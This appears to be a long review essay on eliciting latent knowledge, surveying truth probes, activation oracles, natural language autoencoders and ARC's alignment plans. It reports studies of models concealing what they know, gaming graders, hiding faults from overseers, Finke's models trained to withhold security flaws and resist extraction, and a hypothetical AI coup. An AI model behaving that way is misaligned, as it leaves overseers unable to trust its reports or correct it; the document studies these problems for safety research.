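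A model that answers in whatever way its trainers reward would produce this result. But the study didn't show that the models knew their wrong answers were wrong. A model can also become more convincing by writing more fluently about things it doesn't understand.

### Looking for truth without labels

One way to avoid the labellers' mistakes is to use no labels. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on pairs of contradictory answers. They took each question twice, once with "Yes" added and once with "No", and the probe gave the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. Its loss was

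(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.0025, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across ten language datasets, CCS did better than asking the model directly.

This loss doesn't refer to truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy it as well as knowledge does. If the prompt describes a character with an opinion on every question, "the character agrees" satisfies the loss, because the character doesn't agree with both "Yes" and "No". In their experiments, CCS often found the character's opinion. "A typical person would believe this" satisfies the loss for the same reason, so the loss can't exclude a human simulator.

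Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested probes on "quirky" models. They trained each model further to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was Alice. They could then train a probe on Alice's questions and test it on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the performance the models lost when answering as Bob, or 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. Another method, which flags unusual activations, detected the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

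This experiment nearly separates what a model knows from what a person would say. The model makes predictable errors when it answers as Bob and gives correct answers as Alice, and the researchers know which answers are correct. But the probe was trained on Alice's correct answers, so a probe for "what Alice would say" would do just as well as one for what the model knows. The SmartVault has no equivalent of Alice, because every person is wrong on the hard cases.

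In 2023, the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research published measurement-tampering benchmarks that are closer to the vault, and one of the four datasets is a text version of it. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a trusted set, nobody has tampered with the measurements. In the other examples, every measurement may show success when the outcome didn't occur, and a method has to separate these fakes from real successes without seeing the true labels. A reporter that predicts the measurements is the counterpart of the human simulator, and it fails on every fake. Redwood's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The design meets the test well, but its main weakness is that the researchers built the tampering themselves, in forms simple enough for the models of the time to recognise.

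### Labels that agree with one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compared people's labels directly with what a model could work out. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model:

score = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, and α sets how much weight the sum gets relative to contradictions. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it.

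In the most relevant task, the model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the true labels didn't depend on anyone's judgement. Five annotators were right on about 60% of 100 test pairs, and on 53.8% of the 48 pairs they labelled as examples for the model. The model reached 80% accuracy with ICM's labels, the same as with true labels, and did much worse with the annotators' labels.

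In this experiment the labellers are often wrong, the correct answers come from another source, and the 80% result shows that the model has the information. But labels that are right 53.8% of the time, when guessing gives 50%, are mostly noise. Learning little from noise is different from learning to predict people's mistakes, so the experiment shows the harm of bad labels more clearly than it shows human simulation.

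ICM also matched true labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A reporter that repeated popular beliefs would do badly on these questions, but one that said what a well-informed person believes would do well, since well-informed people wrote the answer key.

ICM finds whichever concept makes the labels easiest to predict from one another, whether or not that concept is truth. A test with pairs of poems showed this. The "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

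Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when something other than truth stands out. They took maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They also used comments from a fact-checking site, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, almost every method followed political leaning more closely than accuracy.

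The maths test bears directly on the human-simulator problem because a character's agreement is a small-scale version of "what somebody would say", and the researchers knew which solutions were right. It shows that looking for coherence doesn't reliably separate truth from opinion, even in arithmetic.

One of the methods was a small-scale version of ARC's baseline scheme. The researchers trained a probe on true and false comparisons of numbers, then applied it to harder subjects. With the larger of two models, it scored 0.87 at ranking safe computer commands above malicious ones when nearly all the unlabelled examples were safe, and no other method scored above 0.75. With the smaller model it scored only 0.67. It also followed political leaning, as the other methods did, so whether it generalised honestly from easy questions depended on the subject and the size of the model. Canavan and colleagues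 warn that in real use, where nobody has the true labels, such failures would go unnoticed.

### What do truth probes read?

A human simulator needs a representation of what people believe, while a direct translator needs a representation of what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides some evidence that models represent the two separately. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish false statements that people of a past era believed from false statements that those people would have rejected. This probe's direction was almost perpendicular to that of a probe for truth, so a statement's position along one direction helps very little in predicting its position along the other.

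That is encouraging, because a reporter could in principle read one without the other. But the truth labels in such datasets are what educated people believe now, so a probe for truth and a probe for current acceptance would give the same results on every example. The paper also acknowledges that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

Probes may also read something that changes during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe trained on a model's first answer, then frozen and applied again after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with whichever answer the model ended up keeping. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that probes capture what a model believes while it writes, which can differ from the truth, and finds that this belief predicts whether the model will take an answer back. Reading belief would be good enough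 for ELK, but pressure from a user may change the reading.

Research on lie detection has a related gap. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing a character who denies the facts. It defines a lie as a departure from what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, and drops every question on which that usual answer is wrong. This definition makes sense for studying role-play, but under it a human simulator never lies, because its usual answers are already what people would believe.

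*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points to the same difficulty. In 96–100% of cases, its probes detected a model that concealed its goal, but they missed one that was sincere about its bad conclusions. A human simulator is more like the sincere model, because it outputs exactly what it calculates.

### Explainers that read activations

A trained explainer is much closer to the reporter that ARC imagined, because it takes questions in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built each explainer, or oracle, from a copy of the target model. They ran the target model on a text, copied its activations, and inserted them at marked positions in a prompt for the oracle, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" They trained the oracle on about a million examples, which included questions about instructions the target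 model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations.

The researchers knew the answers to all of these questions from the text, so training has the same weakness as ARC's baseline scheme. An oracle could learn to reconstruct the text and then answer as any reader would.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether earlier explainers report information from a model's activations that the text alone doesn't provide. On six tasks that other researchers had used to show that explainers work, a model given only the text did as well as one given the activations. For Llama 3.1, both averaged 64%. For Ministral, the text alone gave 68% and the activations 61%.

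They then invented people, trained a target model on biographies of them, and asked an explainer about each person while the target model processed a text about that person. In one version, the facts suited the names. In a second, they shuffled the facts among the names, and in a third, they also made up the countries and music genres.

| What the target model had learned | Country, from activations | Country, from text alone | Music, from activations | Music, from text alone |
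|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that suit the names | 72% | 36% | 33% | 9% |
| The same facts, shuffled | 3% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Made-up countries and genres | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shuffled version is one of the most informative designs so far because the researchers knew what the target model had learned, and it usually differed from what a person would guess. They had assigned each name's nationality themselves, whereas a person who saw only the name would guess a matching one. When the explainer read the shuffled model's activations, its answers were roughly what a reader would expect from the name, and they fitted the original, unshuffled facts better than the facts the model had learned.

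Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment, teaching the made-up facts to the explainer but not to the target model. The explainer still gave the made-up answer 45% of the time when asked about favourite food, and between 12% and 28% of the time on the other questions. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 10% or more, but luck doesn't explain the 45%, which came from the explainer reporting its own memory as if it were the target's.

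Karvonen and colleagues ran their own shuffled test with oracles that had more varied training. The oracles scored about 14% on three openly available models, where untrained copies scored about 5%, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. So a better-trained explainer can read some facts that appear nowhere in the text. But the target models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what the models knew. Some of that knowledge may not have been available to read, because the same models did little better than chance when the questions were rewritten as yes-or-no questions.

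*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles scored at or near chance on three tests in which nearby text couldn't supply the answer. When asked what answer a model was about to give to an arithmetic problem, the oracle produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was. A forum post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, adds that an oracle could barely tell whether a model was about to answer A or B, with a score of 0.55.

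The post also describes Chinese models that deny facts the Chinese government censors. This looks like an ideal case for ELK because the researchers know the facts and the models seem to know them too. But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of such a model, so it already knows the censored facts and could state them without reading the activations. Removing the activations made the oracle answer more readily.

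An explainer's vague answers are also hard to prove wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a safety test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

### Describing activations without answers

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic used no labelled questions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One part of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both parts are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original, so no person judges whether the description is true. The descriptions carried enough information to recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

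This removes people's view of the text less completely than it seems to. The describing part produced nonsense before training, so the researchers first taught it to imitate another Claude model's summaries of the text. It therefore starts out describing the text as a reader would.

Rebuilding the activation needn't favour the truth either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score is computed by comparing lists of numbers, without checking any claim. A description could work like a library's shelf mark, which identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, although simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

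Some of Anthropic's case studies are more persuasive. In one, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and had Claude Opus 4.6 use it. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces causes inside the network gave the same result. In another, the model chose even numbers because its instructions rewarded them. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted it back into an activation and put the change into the model. The model then gave odd numbers more often, so the description must have captured something it was using.

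Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to see whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on real tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. A person reading the same transcripts would change their guess in the same way, so this result can't show whether the descriptions reflect the model's internal state or just the text. The researchers got stronger evidence by altering the model's internal sense of being tested, which changed the descriptions as expected. They acknowledge that nobody can observe what the model really believes. The descriptions also make many false claims about the text, which anyone can check, although they usually get the general theme right.

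In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B about an author's age group, an author's native language and the period in which a book was written. These facts were known, but a chat model normally has no reason to mention them. The researchers worded each question 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model did better when it saw descriptions of its own activations than when it saw the text.

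The answers come from records, and the same reader model reads both the text and the descriptions, so the improvement can't be due to a more capable reader. This is good evidence that the model has information it doesn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so these facts are hidden only from a weak reader. ARC worried about facts that the most capable available judge would get wrong.

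They also found that more training didn't always help. Scores on the period of a book rose at first and then fell, even as the rebuilt activations kept improving. Repeating the original text can help the second part rebuild the activation, but a reporter that does this tells its reader nothing that isn't already in the text. A variant that saw 12 positions at once copied runs of about 11 tokens on average, compared with about 3 for the standard version.

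### Secrets that researchers planted

Researchers can also establish what a model knows by training the knowledge into it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play Taboo, giving clues to a secret word without saying it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) added a model that follows a coded instruction and one that knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.

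Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model, and scored 59% against 52% on the coded instruction. Methods that don't look inside were competitive, and they beat the oracle on one of the three secrets. The best of them had the model continue a message that began with words like "The secret is". A commenter on the secret-keeping models discussed one possible explanation for why methods that look inside the model did poorly, which is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations at that moment. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, had more success by describing how the activations differ from those of the original model, which revealed the word for most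 Taboo models.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that oracles did worse when they had trained on the model they had to read. For Taboo models that had trained only on the game, an ordinary oracle named the secret word 94% of the time. An oracle that had trained on a model with a different secret managed 71%, and one that had trained on a model with the same secret managed only 35%. A simple probe could still find the word inside the failing oracle, which had received the information but learned not to say it.

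This could be a problem for any scheme that trains a reporter on the model it will monitor. If a fact is always present in training but the training answers never mention it, the reporter may omit that fact while reporting others.

Experiments with planted secrets satisfy the conditions about truth and knowledge, but the people in them don't know the word, whereas the vault's owner is confidently wrong about the diamond. A closer test would have the model give clues that lead most people to guess the wrong word, then check whether the reporter names that guess or the real word.

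### What models say about themselves

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

Here the tracing shows what the network did, and the model's account is what a person would say. But a translator may have had nothing to report. The network used two paths, but it may not have represented that fact anywhere, and doing so wouldn't have helped it predict text. The case shows that a model's account of itself can come from human explanations, but not that the model was withholding something it knew.

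A model's stated confidence is a better example. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites work from 2026 in which a probe could predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct, while the model's stated confidence was almost uninformative. The researchers could check the answers, so the probe's success shows that the models had this information in usable form but failed to report it. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes a similar gap in written reasoning. Probes showed that models sometimes had their final answer well before they stopped writing out the steps, and stopping early cut the text by up to 68%.

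Models have some access to their own states. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept to a model while it worked, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 named the concept about 20% of the time. Researchers can check the model's answer because they know which concept they added. The text gives no hint of the concept, so a model that said what a reader would expect would report nothing unusual. The main limitation is that an artificial disturbance may be easier or harder to report than something the model worked out for itself.

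Developers have also begun to train models to report honestly on their own behavior. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described training a version of GPT-5 to add a "confession" after its answer, stating where it had broken its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and didn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model wasn't penalized for admitting a fault. It often confessed to faults it had concealed in its answer, and training improved this modestly. But a person or another model has to grade the confession, and when the grader would miss a fault, a confession that matches the grader's belief scores at least as well as an accurate one.

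*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a way to get past the grader's limits. During training, the developers vary the quality of the oversight and tell the model how good it is. When they use the model, they tell it to expect an ideal evaluator, hoping it will apply what it knows about what such an evaluator would notice. A model could satisfy this training by reporting what it knows, or by predicting what an ever better-informed person would conclude, like the reporter that beat ARC's second labelling scheme. To tell which it is doing, the developers would need test cases where they know that even the strongest evaluator from training is wrong, perhaps because they planted the truth in the model themselves.

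## How central is eliciting latent knowledge to alignment?

ELK leaves out most of what alignment theorists usually study, so researchers can start work on it without an account of human values, a theory of agency or a view on how an AI should make decisions. Christiano and colleagues still thought it might contain the real difficulty of alignment, because truthful answers to plain questions could fill the main gap in a larger plan for training AI safely.

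### The Cakey plan

The plan starts from an AI called Cakey. Suppose the most efficient way to train extremely intelligent systems turned out to be having them bake cakes and scoring each cake from 1 to 10. Once Cakey was smart enough, it would launch a coup and force people to give its cakes 10 for the rest of time. ARC wanted the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have gained, without training anything that cares about cake scores. It proposed four steps:

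1. Use imitative generalisation and amplification to search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. The most helpful instruction may be opaque, such as a physics simulation that nobody can interpret. Solve ELK to find what in it corresponds to "people" being "alive".
3. Give the assisted person the simulation and this correspondence, and have them score predicted futures.
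4. Train a reward model on those scores, then train a new Cakey on the reward.

ARC admitted that every step of the plan had problems, but after looking for hard cases it judged that ELK contained much of the plan's difficulty. It also thought the narrowest form of ELK would be enough, because the person scoring the futures would only need to know mundane facts about them.

### Choosing a delegate

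Mundane facts alone don't seem to be enough to judge how good a future is. A narrow reporter can't answer "How good are the consequences of this action?", and judging the far future may take concepts that people don't have yet, such as a way to tell whether an alien form of life matters morally. ARC proposed a kind of indirect normativity, which means specifying a process for reaching a judgement instead of the judgement itself.

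In this process, the person judges only the next 24 hours. Suppose the AI could lock the door tonight or leave it unlocked, and the person gets fed in one of the resulting tomorrows and misses a meal in the other. The person uses the reporter to check that the people on camera really are as they appear, then picks the future self they would rather hand decisions to. Call that self H₁. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick, H₂, and continues for a long time:

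person today → H₁ → H₂ → … → final delegate

The AI then takes the action it predicts the final delegate would like best. Each choice is local, but later delegates have had time to learn, so they can evaluate things the first person couldn't.

As in Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, the AI doesn't have to predict in detail what distant people will want, only to keep them safe and gather resources for them. But small errors could add up. If each link had one chance in 10,000 of going wrong, a chain of 10,000 links would stay sound only about 37% of the time. ARC replied that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people's daily choices affect who they become.

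### Manipulation that nobody notices

Unlike in ordinary life, an AI would be searching for whatever the final delegate will approve of, and the easiest way to win approval may be to make the delegates easy to please. To address this, ARC proposed having people from one possible future judge a different one, so that manipulating the people in a future wouldn't raise that future's score.

Some interference is outside the scope of narrow ELK. A truthful reporter can distinguish people who are actually safe from a fake video showing them safe. ARC didn't expect it to distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. For example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips could make a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to decide that paperclips are great and start making lots of them. The viewer could review their own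 reasoning and find nothing wrong with it.

This kind of manipulation is rare unless someone is aiming for it, and ARC hoped to use that fact. Beforehand, the viewer had no strong preference about which advertisement to watch. Suppose there were 1,000 advertisements, each leading to a different version of the viewer, and 999 of those versions would dislike a world devoted to paperclips. The AI can then discount the one that disagrees, without knowing how the advertisement worked or even that it was manipulative.

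The rule backfires when normal conditions are rare. If most other mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad without obvious symptoms, the average verdict would come from people who had gone mad. ARC therefore added a preference for conditions like those people are adapted to. The AI would also have to report what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently, which may go beyond ELK. ARC thought it fairly plausible that this would still be an open problem after someone solved narrow ELK. That is a large concession, because narrow ELK is enough for the Cakey plan only if something else handles manipulation.

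### Deceptive alignment

Even a perfect reward doesn't determine what a model trained on it will want. The model might behave well in training and seek power afterwards. Christiano and colleagues expected the techniques for ELK to carry over to this problem, because both problems need a penalty that favours an honest policy over another policy with the same loss. Developers might also use imitative generalisation to learn what an agent would know without creating the agent.

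The two problems have the same form, but ARC designed its penalties around features of the human simulator, such as its dependence on the predicted video. A deceptive agent might not have those features.

### What optimists have to believe

According to Christiano and colleagues, people who expected alignment to work out in practice seemed to hold one of two views. Some thought ELK would be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent AI. Others thought developers could get by with weaker systems, trained by methods such as debate that break tasks into pieces people can understand. They expected these systems to then help developers reach a safer position, perhaps by solving alignment themselves.

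Nobody ARC had spoken to thought that ELK would be a real problem and that people could still leave it unsolved. Leaving it unsolved would mean, for example, trusting AI systems that build a factory in Tanzania when nobody can tell whether the factory makes drones to kill everyone.

If so, ELK is central in the sense that every promising alignment plan needs either a solution to it or a reason it won't come up. But that doesn't show that ELK is most of the difficulty of alignment. A plan that relies on weaker systems may avoid ELK and still fail for other reasons.

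Christiano gave 50% odds that a worst-case solution was possible and, in December 2021, a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change ARC's view of the problem. His co-authors had different views. ARC argued that the work would be useful even without a solution, because knowing where reporters fail tells developers what to measure and how far to trust methods like debate.

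### An honest reporter can miss the theft

Adam Shimi's *Is ELK enough?*, based on joint work with Flint, Wentworth and another researcher, describes plans that would defeat a perfect direct translator. In one, the vault permanently feeds its sensors what they would have shown if it had done nothing. The predictor never has to forecast the real room again, so an efficient one might stop tracking the real diamond and use the same variable for the fake one, which behaves identically. When the owner asks whether the diamond is there, the translator would then read that variable and answer "yes", even if the real diamond is gone.

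The owner could ask the predictor whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. But suppose the plan creates an AI smarter than the predictor. Just as a chess player can predict losing to Magnus Carlsen without predicting his next move, the predictor might foresee that the footage will look normal without ever working out whether there was tampering. The owner would then have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper. Shimi worried that there might be many such cases, each needing a more indirect question. He claimed only that a worst-case analysis can't easily exclude such predictors, not that they are likely.

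None of this violates ARC's definition of a solution, which only forbids the model from giving answers it knows are worse. One commenter replied that an AI can't use facts it doesn't know to betray anyone. Shimi answered that the planner, which chooses the actions, might know things the predictor doesn't. The commenter preferred a design in which the planner, predictor and reporter share most of one network, so that the reporter can read what the planner knows. Shimi agreed that his examples wouldn't apply to that design, and restated his result as a limit on ELK when nobody has access to the planner.

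The shared network doesn't rescue the simplest SmartVault, whose planner is only an exhaustive search and knows nothing that a reporter could read.

### When abilities jump

In July 2022, Soares went through a range of alignment plans and argued that most of them avoided the central problem. He expected a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training while its alignment doesn't. He gave three reasons why a reporter trained alongside the AI wouldn't survive this:

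- The new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as much of humanity's knowledge accumulated in culture and not in genes. Training might then be unable to correct the bad behaviour quickly.
- The AI's concepts might become unreadable. Someone scanning mammal brains throughout evolution might decode the visual cortex, then find the same tools of little use on a primate reasoning about topology.
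- A reporter that did keep up would itself have to be very capable, and something would have to keep it truthful through the same jump.

Soares thought that keeping an AI truthful through a jump in its capabilities would be as big an advance as making one that reliably maximises diamond. He considered truth a harder target than diamond because it depends on what the listener believes and on which translations of alien concepts count as manipulation. A truthful AI would still have to accept correction.

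Christiano replied that training updates the reporter along with the model, so it isn't a separate AI trying to decode an alien mind, and the task is to find a good reporter after one small training step, given a good one before it. He asked for an example of a computation that such a reporter couldn't follow. ARC had considered AIs whose abilities generalise through causal models, long chains of deduction or learning after deployment, and he saw no fatal problem in any of these cases. He compared the criticism to telling a cryptographer not to bother defending against a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard.

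But ARC already had one such example, the predictor that develops a new method of forecasting partway through training. It is a concrete version of the worry about unreadable concepts that doesn't depend on a sudden jump.

Wentworth objected to the method, arguing that if turning a vague difficulty into a concrete one is the hard part, a group that works only on concrete difficulties will never reach it. Christiano answered that "concrete" didn't mean formal, and that he knew of no alignment strategy that had overcome every concrete difficulty and then failed for a reason nobody could describe.

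### Are the concepts there to find?

Soares made an exception for Wentworth's work on natural abstraction, the idea that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds end up sharing them. He doubted the idea but thought it addressed the real problem.

According to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, if natural abstraction works, most human concepts translate faithfully into a strong AI's ontology, and the translation isn't very long. He gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right that natural abstraction doesn't work. A short translation would remove ARC's main reason to expect human simulation to be simpler than direct translation. But a human simulator and a direct translator would both still fit the labels, so training could still produce the simulator.

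In a 2024 companion piece, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that he and Christiano disagreed mainly about how hard it is to check a solution to a problem. He thought Christiano believes it is generally easy. If checking is hard, a truthful reporter would be less useful, because the owner could get honest answers but might not know which questions to ask, as Shimi's examples also suggest.

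McGrath said that the relation between human and AI ontologies was part of his motivation for studying AlphaZero's chess concepts. He was unimpressed by the later attempts to solve ELK directly, which he said often reinvented existing methods. He would rather build the core challenge into a tractable project, such as extracting new scientific knowledge from a model like AlphaFold.

### Does it have to work every time?

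A method fails ARC's test if it usually, but not always, produces honest reporters. Some researchers think this is the wrong test. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues rules out only a guarantee of honesty, so a developer who would be satisfied with a method that works 99 times in 100 can accept the theorem and still look for one.

Even if ELK is impossible in general, one researcher suggested two ways it might still be solvable in practice. AI concepts might stay close enough to human ones that translating between them never gets very complex, or science might scale easily enough for people to keep up. Each possibility would contradict an assumption in one of ARC's counterexamples.

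Relying on ordinary generalisation also has some support. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that they get better at this with scale. It interprets this to mean that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. But relying on generalisation also requires stronger models to report that knowledge where nobody can check it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

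In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before AI is broadly superhuman, so he thought the optimists could be right. He also thought there was a very good chance that the methods hold up in principle but developers apply them badly.

His account of how the methods might break down resembles the problem of choosing between reporters, where a human simulator can do as well in training as a direct translator. Developers can penalise the bad behaviour they see, but this may produce models that try harder to avoid the penalty. Different attempts to improve generalisation would then tend to fail together.

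### The exchange with Alfour

In December 2022, Christiano debated these questions in writing with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* shows how he saw ELK's role in alignment at the time. He described one network with two heads. One head proposes plans, and the other, the supervisor, answers questions about the plans' effects. A person uses those answers to decide the rewards for both heads.

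He saw two main ways for this to fail: the evaluations might not be good enough, or the model might be deceptively aligned. He worked on the case where the network implicitly understands the consequences of a plan but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding. He expected the supervisor's answers to be at least as good as the planner's implicit beliefs, since gradient descent could always produce a supervisor that reports those beliefs, and would produce a different one only if it got a lower loss. This argument isn't enough, because a human simulator does at least as well on people's labels.

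Alfour objected that an AI that keeps notes on the internet and uses outside tools may become part of a larger system, and that the beliefs inside the network may then matter less and less. Christiano called this "buck-passing". In his view, Alfour was arguing that aligning an AI is hard because the AI will build or join something hard to align, without explaining why that next thing is hard. He compared this to people worrying, before the invention of writing, about how writing might change human values. Those people would have had a long time to deal with the problem, and AI systems would solve such problems faster as well as cause them faster.

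He conceded that even one network with something as simple as pencil and paper could think in ways qualitatively different from anything inside the network. Such a system could deliberately disempower everyone without the network representing that fact internally. Even an honest reporter that reads the network would then be unable to report it.

### ELK in current research agendas

ARC still refers readers to the 2021 report for its broader agenda, according to homepage text reproduced on the reference site Longterm Wiki. In the same text, ARC describes its current work as outperforming random sampling. Between that report and its current work, ARC described its focus as combining formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

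In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano called ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan if more ordinary methods fail. He sorted most other alignment research into three kinds: shaping how models generalise, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. ARC plans to explain why a model behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict when it will stop behaving well, and use that prediction to design a better loss function.

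The idea closest to ELK, a loss defined by the causes of what people observe, appears only in a footnote. Christiano wrote there that ARC hadn't spent much time on it recently because finding explanations at all would probably be the bottleneck. He had hoped in 2021 to work on ELK directly, but by 2026 it was something to return to if earlier work succeeded.

Other researchers still treat ELK as a basic obstacle. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses the objection that honest outputs guarantee little if they can differ from what a model believes. It proposes a "Scientist AI" meant to make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Users can phrase a query as a statement of fact or as something a person said, and only the factual form is supposed to draw on the system's beliefs. The system must also name the hidden variables behind its explanations, and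 training penalises it for assigning them inconsistent probabilities.

ELK requires separating "it is true" from "somebody would say it", even for facts that nobody can label. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also cover non-agentic systems of this kind, so the consistency penalty has to enforce this separation where feedback can't. ARC found that a dishonest reporter might pass consistency checks too. According to its own account, the 2026 design might also never surface beliefs that the system can't put into words.

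In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (October 2026) called ELK a key problem in AI safety, but with a different emphasis. For him, it means extracting information from a misaligned model that knows more than its overseer. He trained models to find security flaws in code and report them when the overseer knows the answer, but withhold them when they think the overseer doesn't. He also wanted the models to resist attempts to extract the answer and to keep the ability they were hiding. His strongest model resisted much better than earlier ones.

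These models share the human simulator's most awkward property, looking honest wherever the overseer can check. But the overseer would understand the answers they conceal, so a method that works on them could still fail on a model whose concepts have no simple human counterpart. Finke's version of the problem is much easier to test than ARC's, but it leaves out ontology identification.
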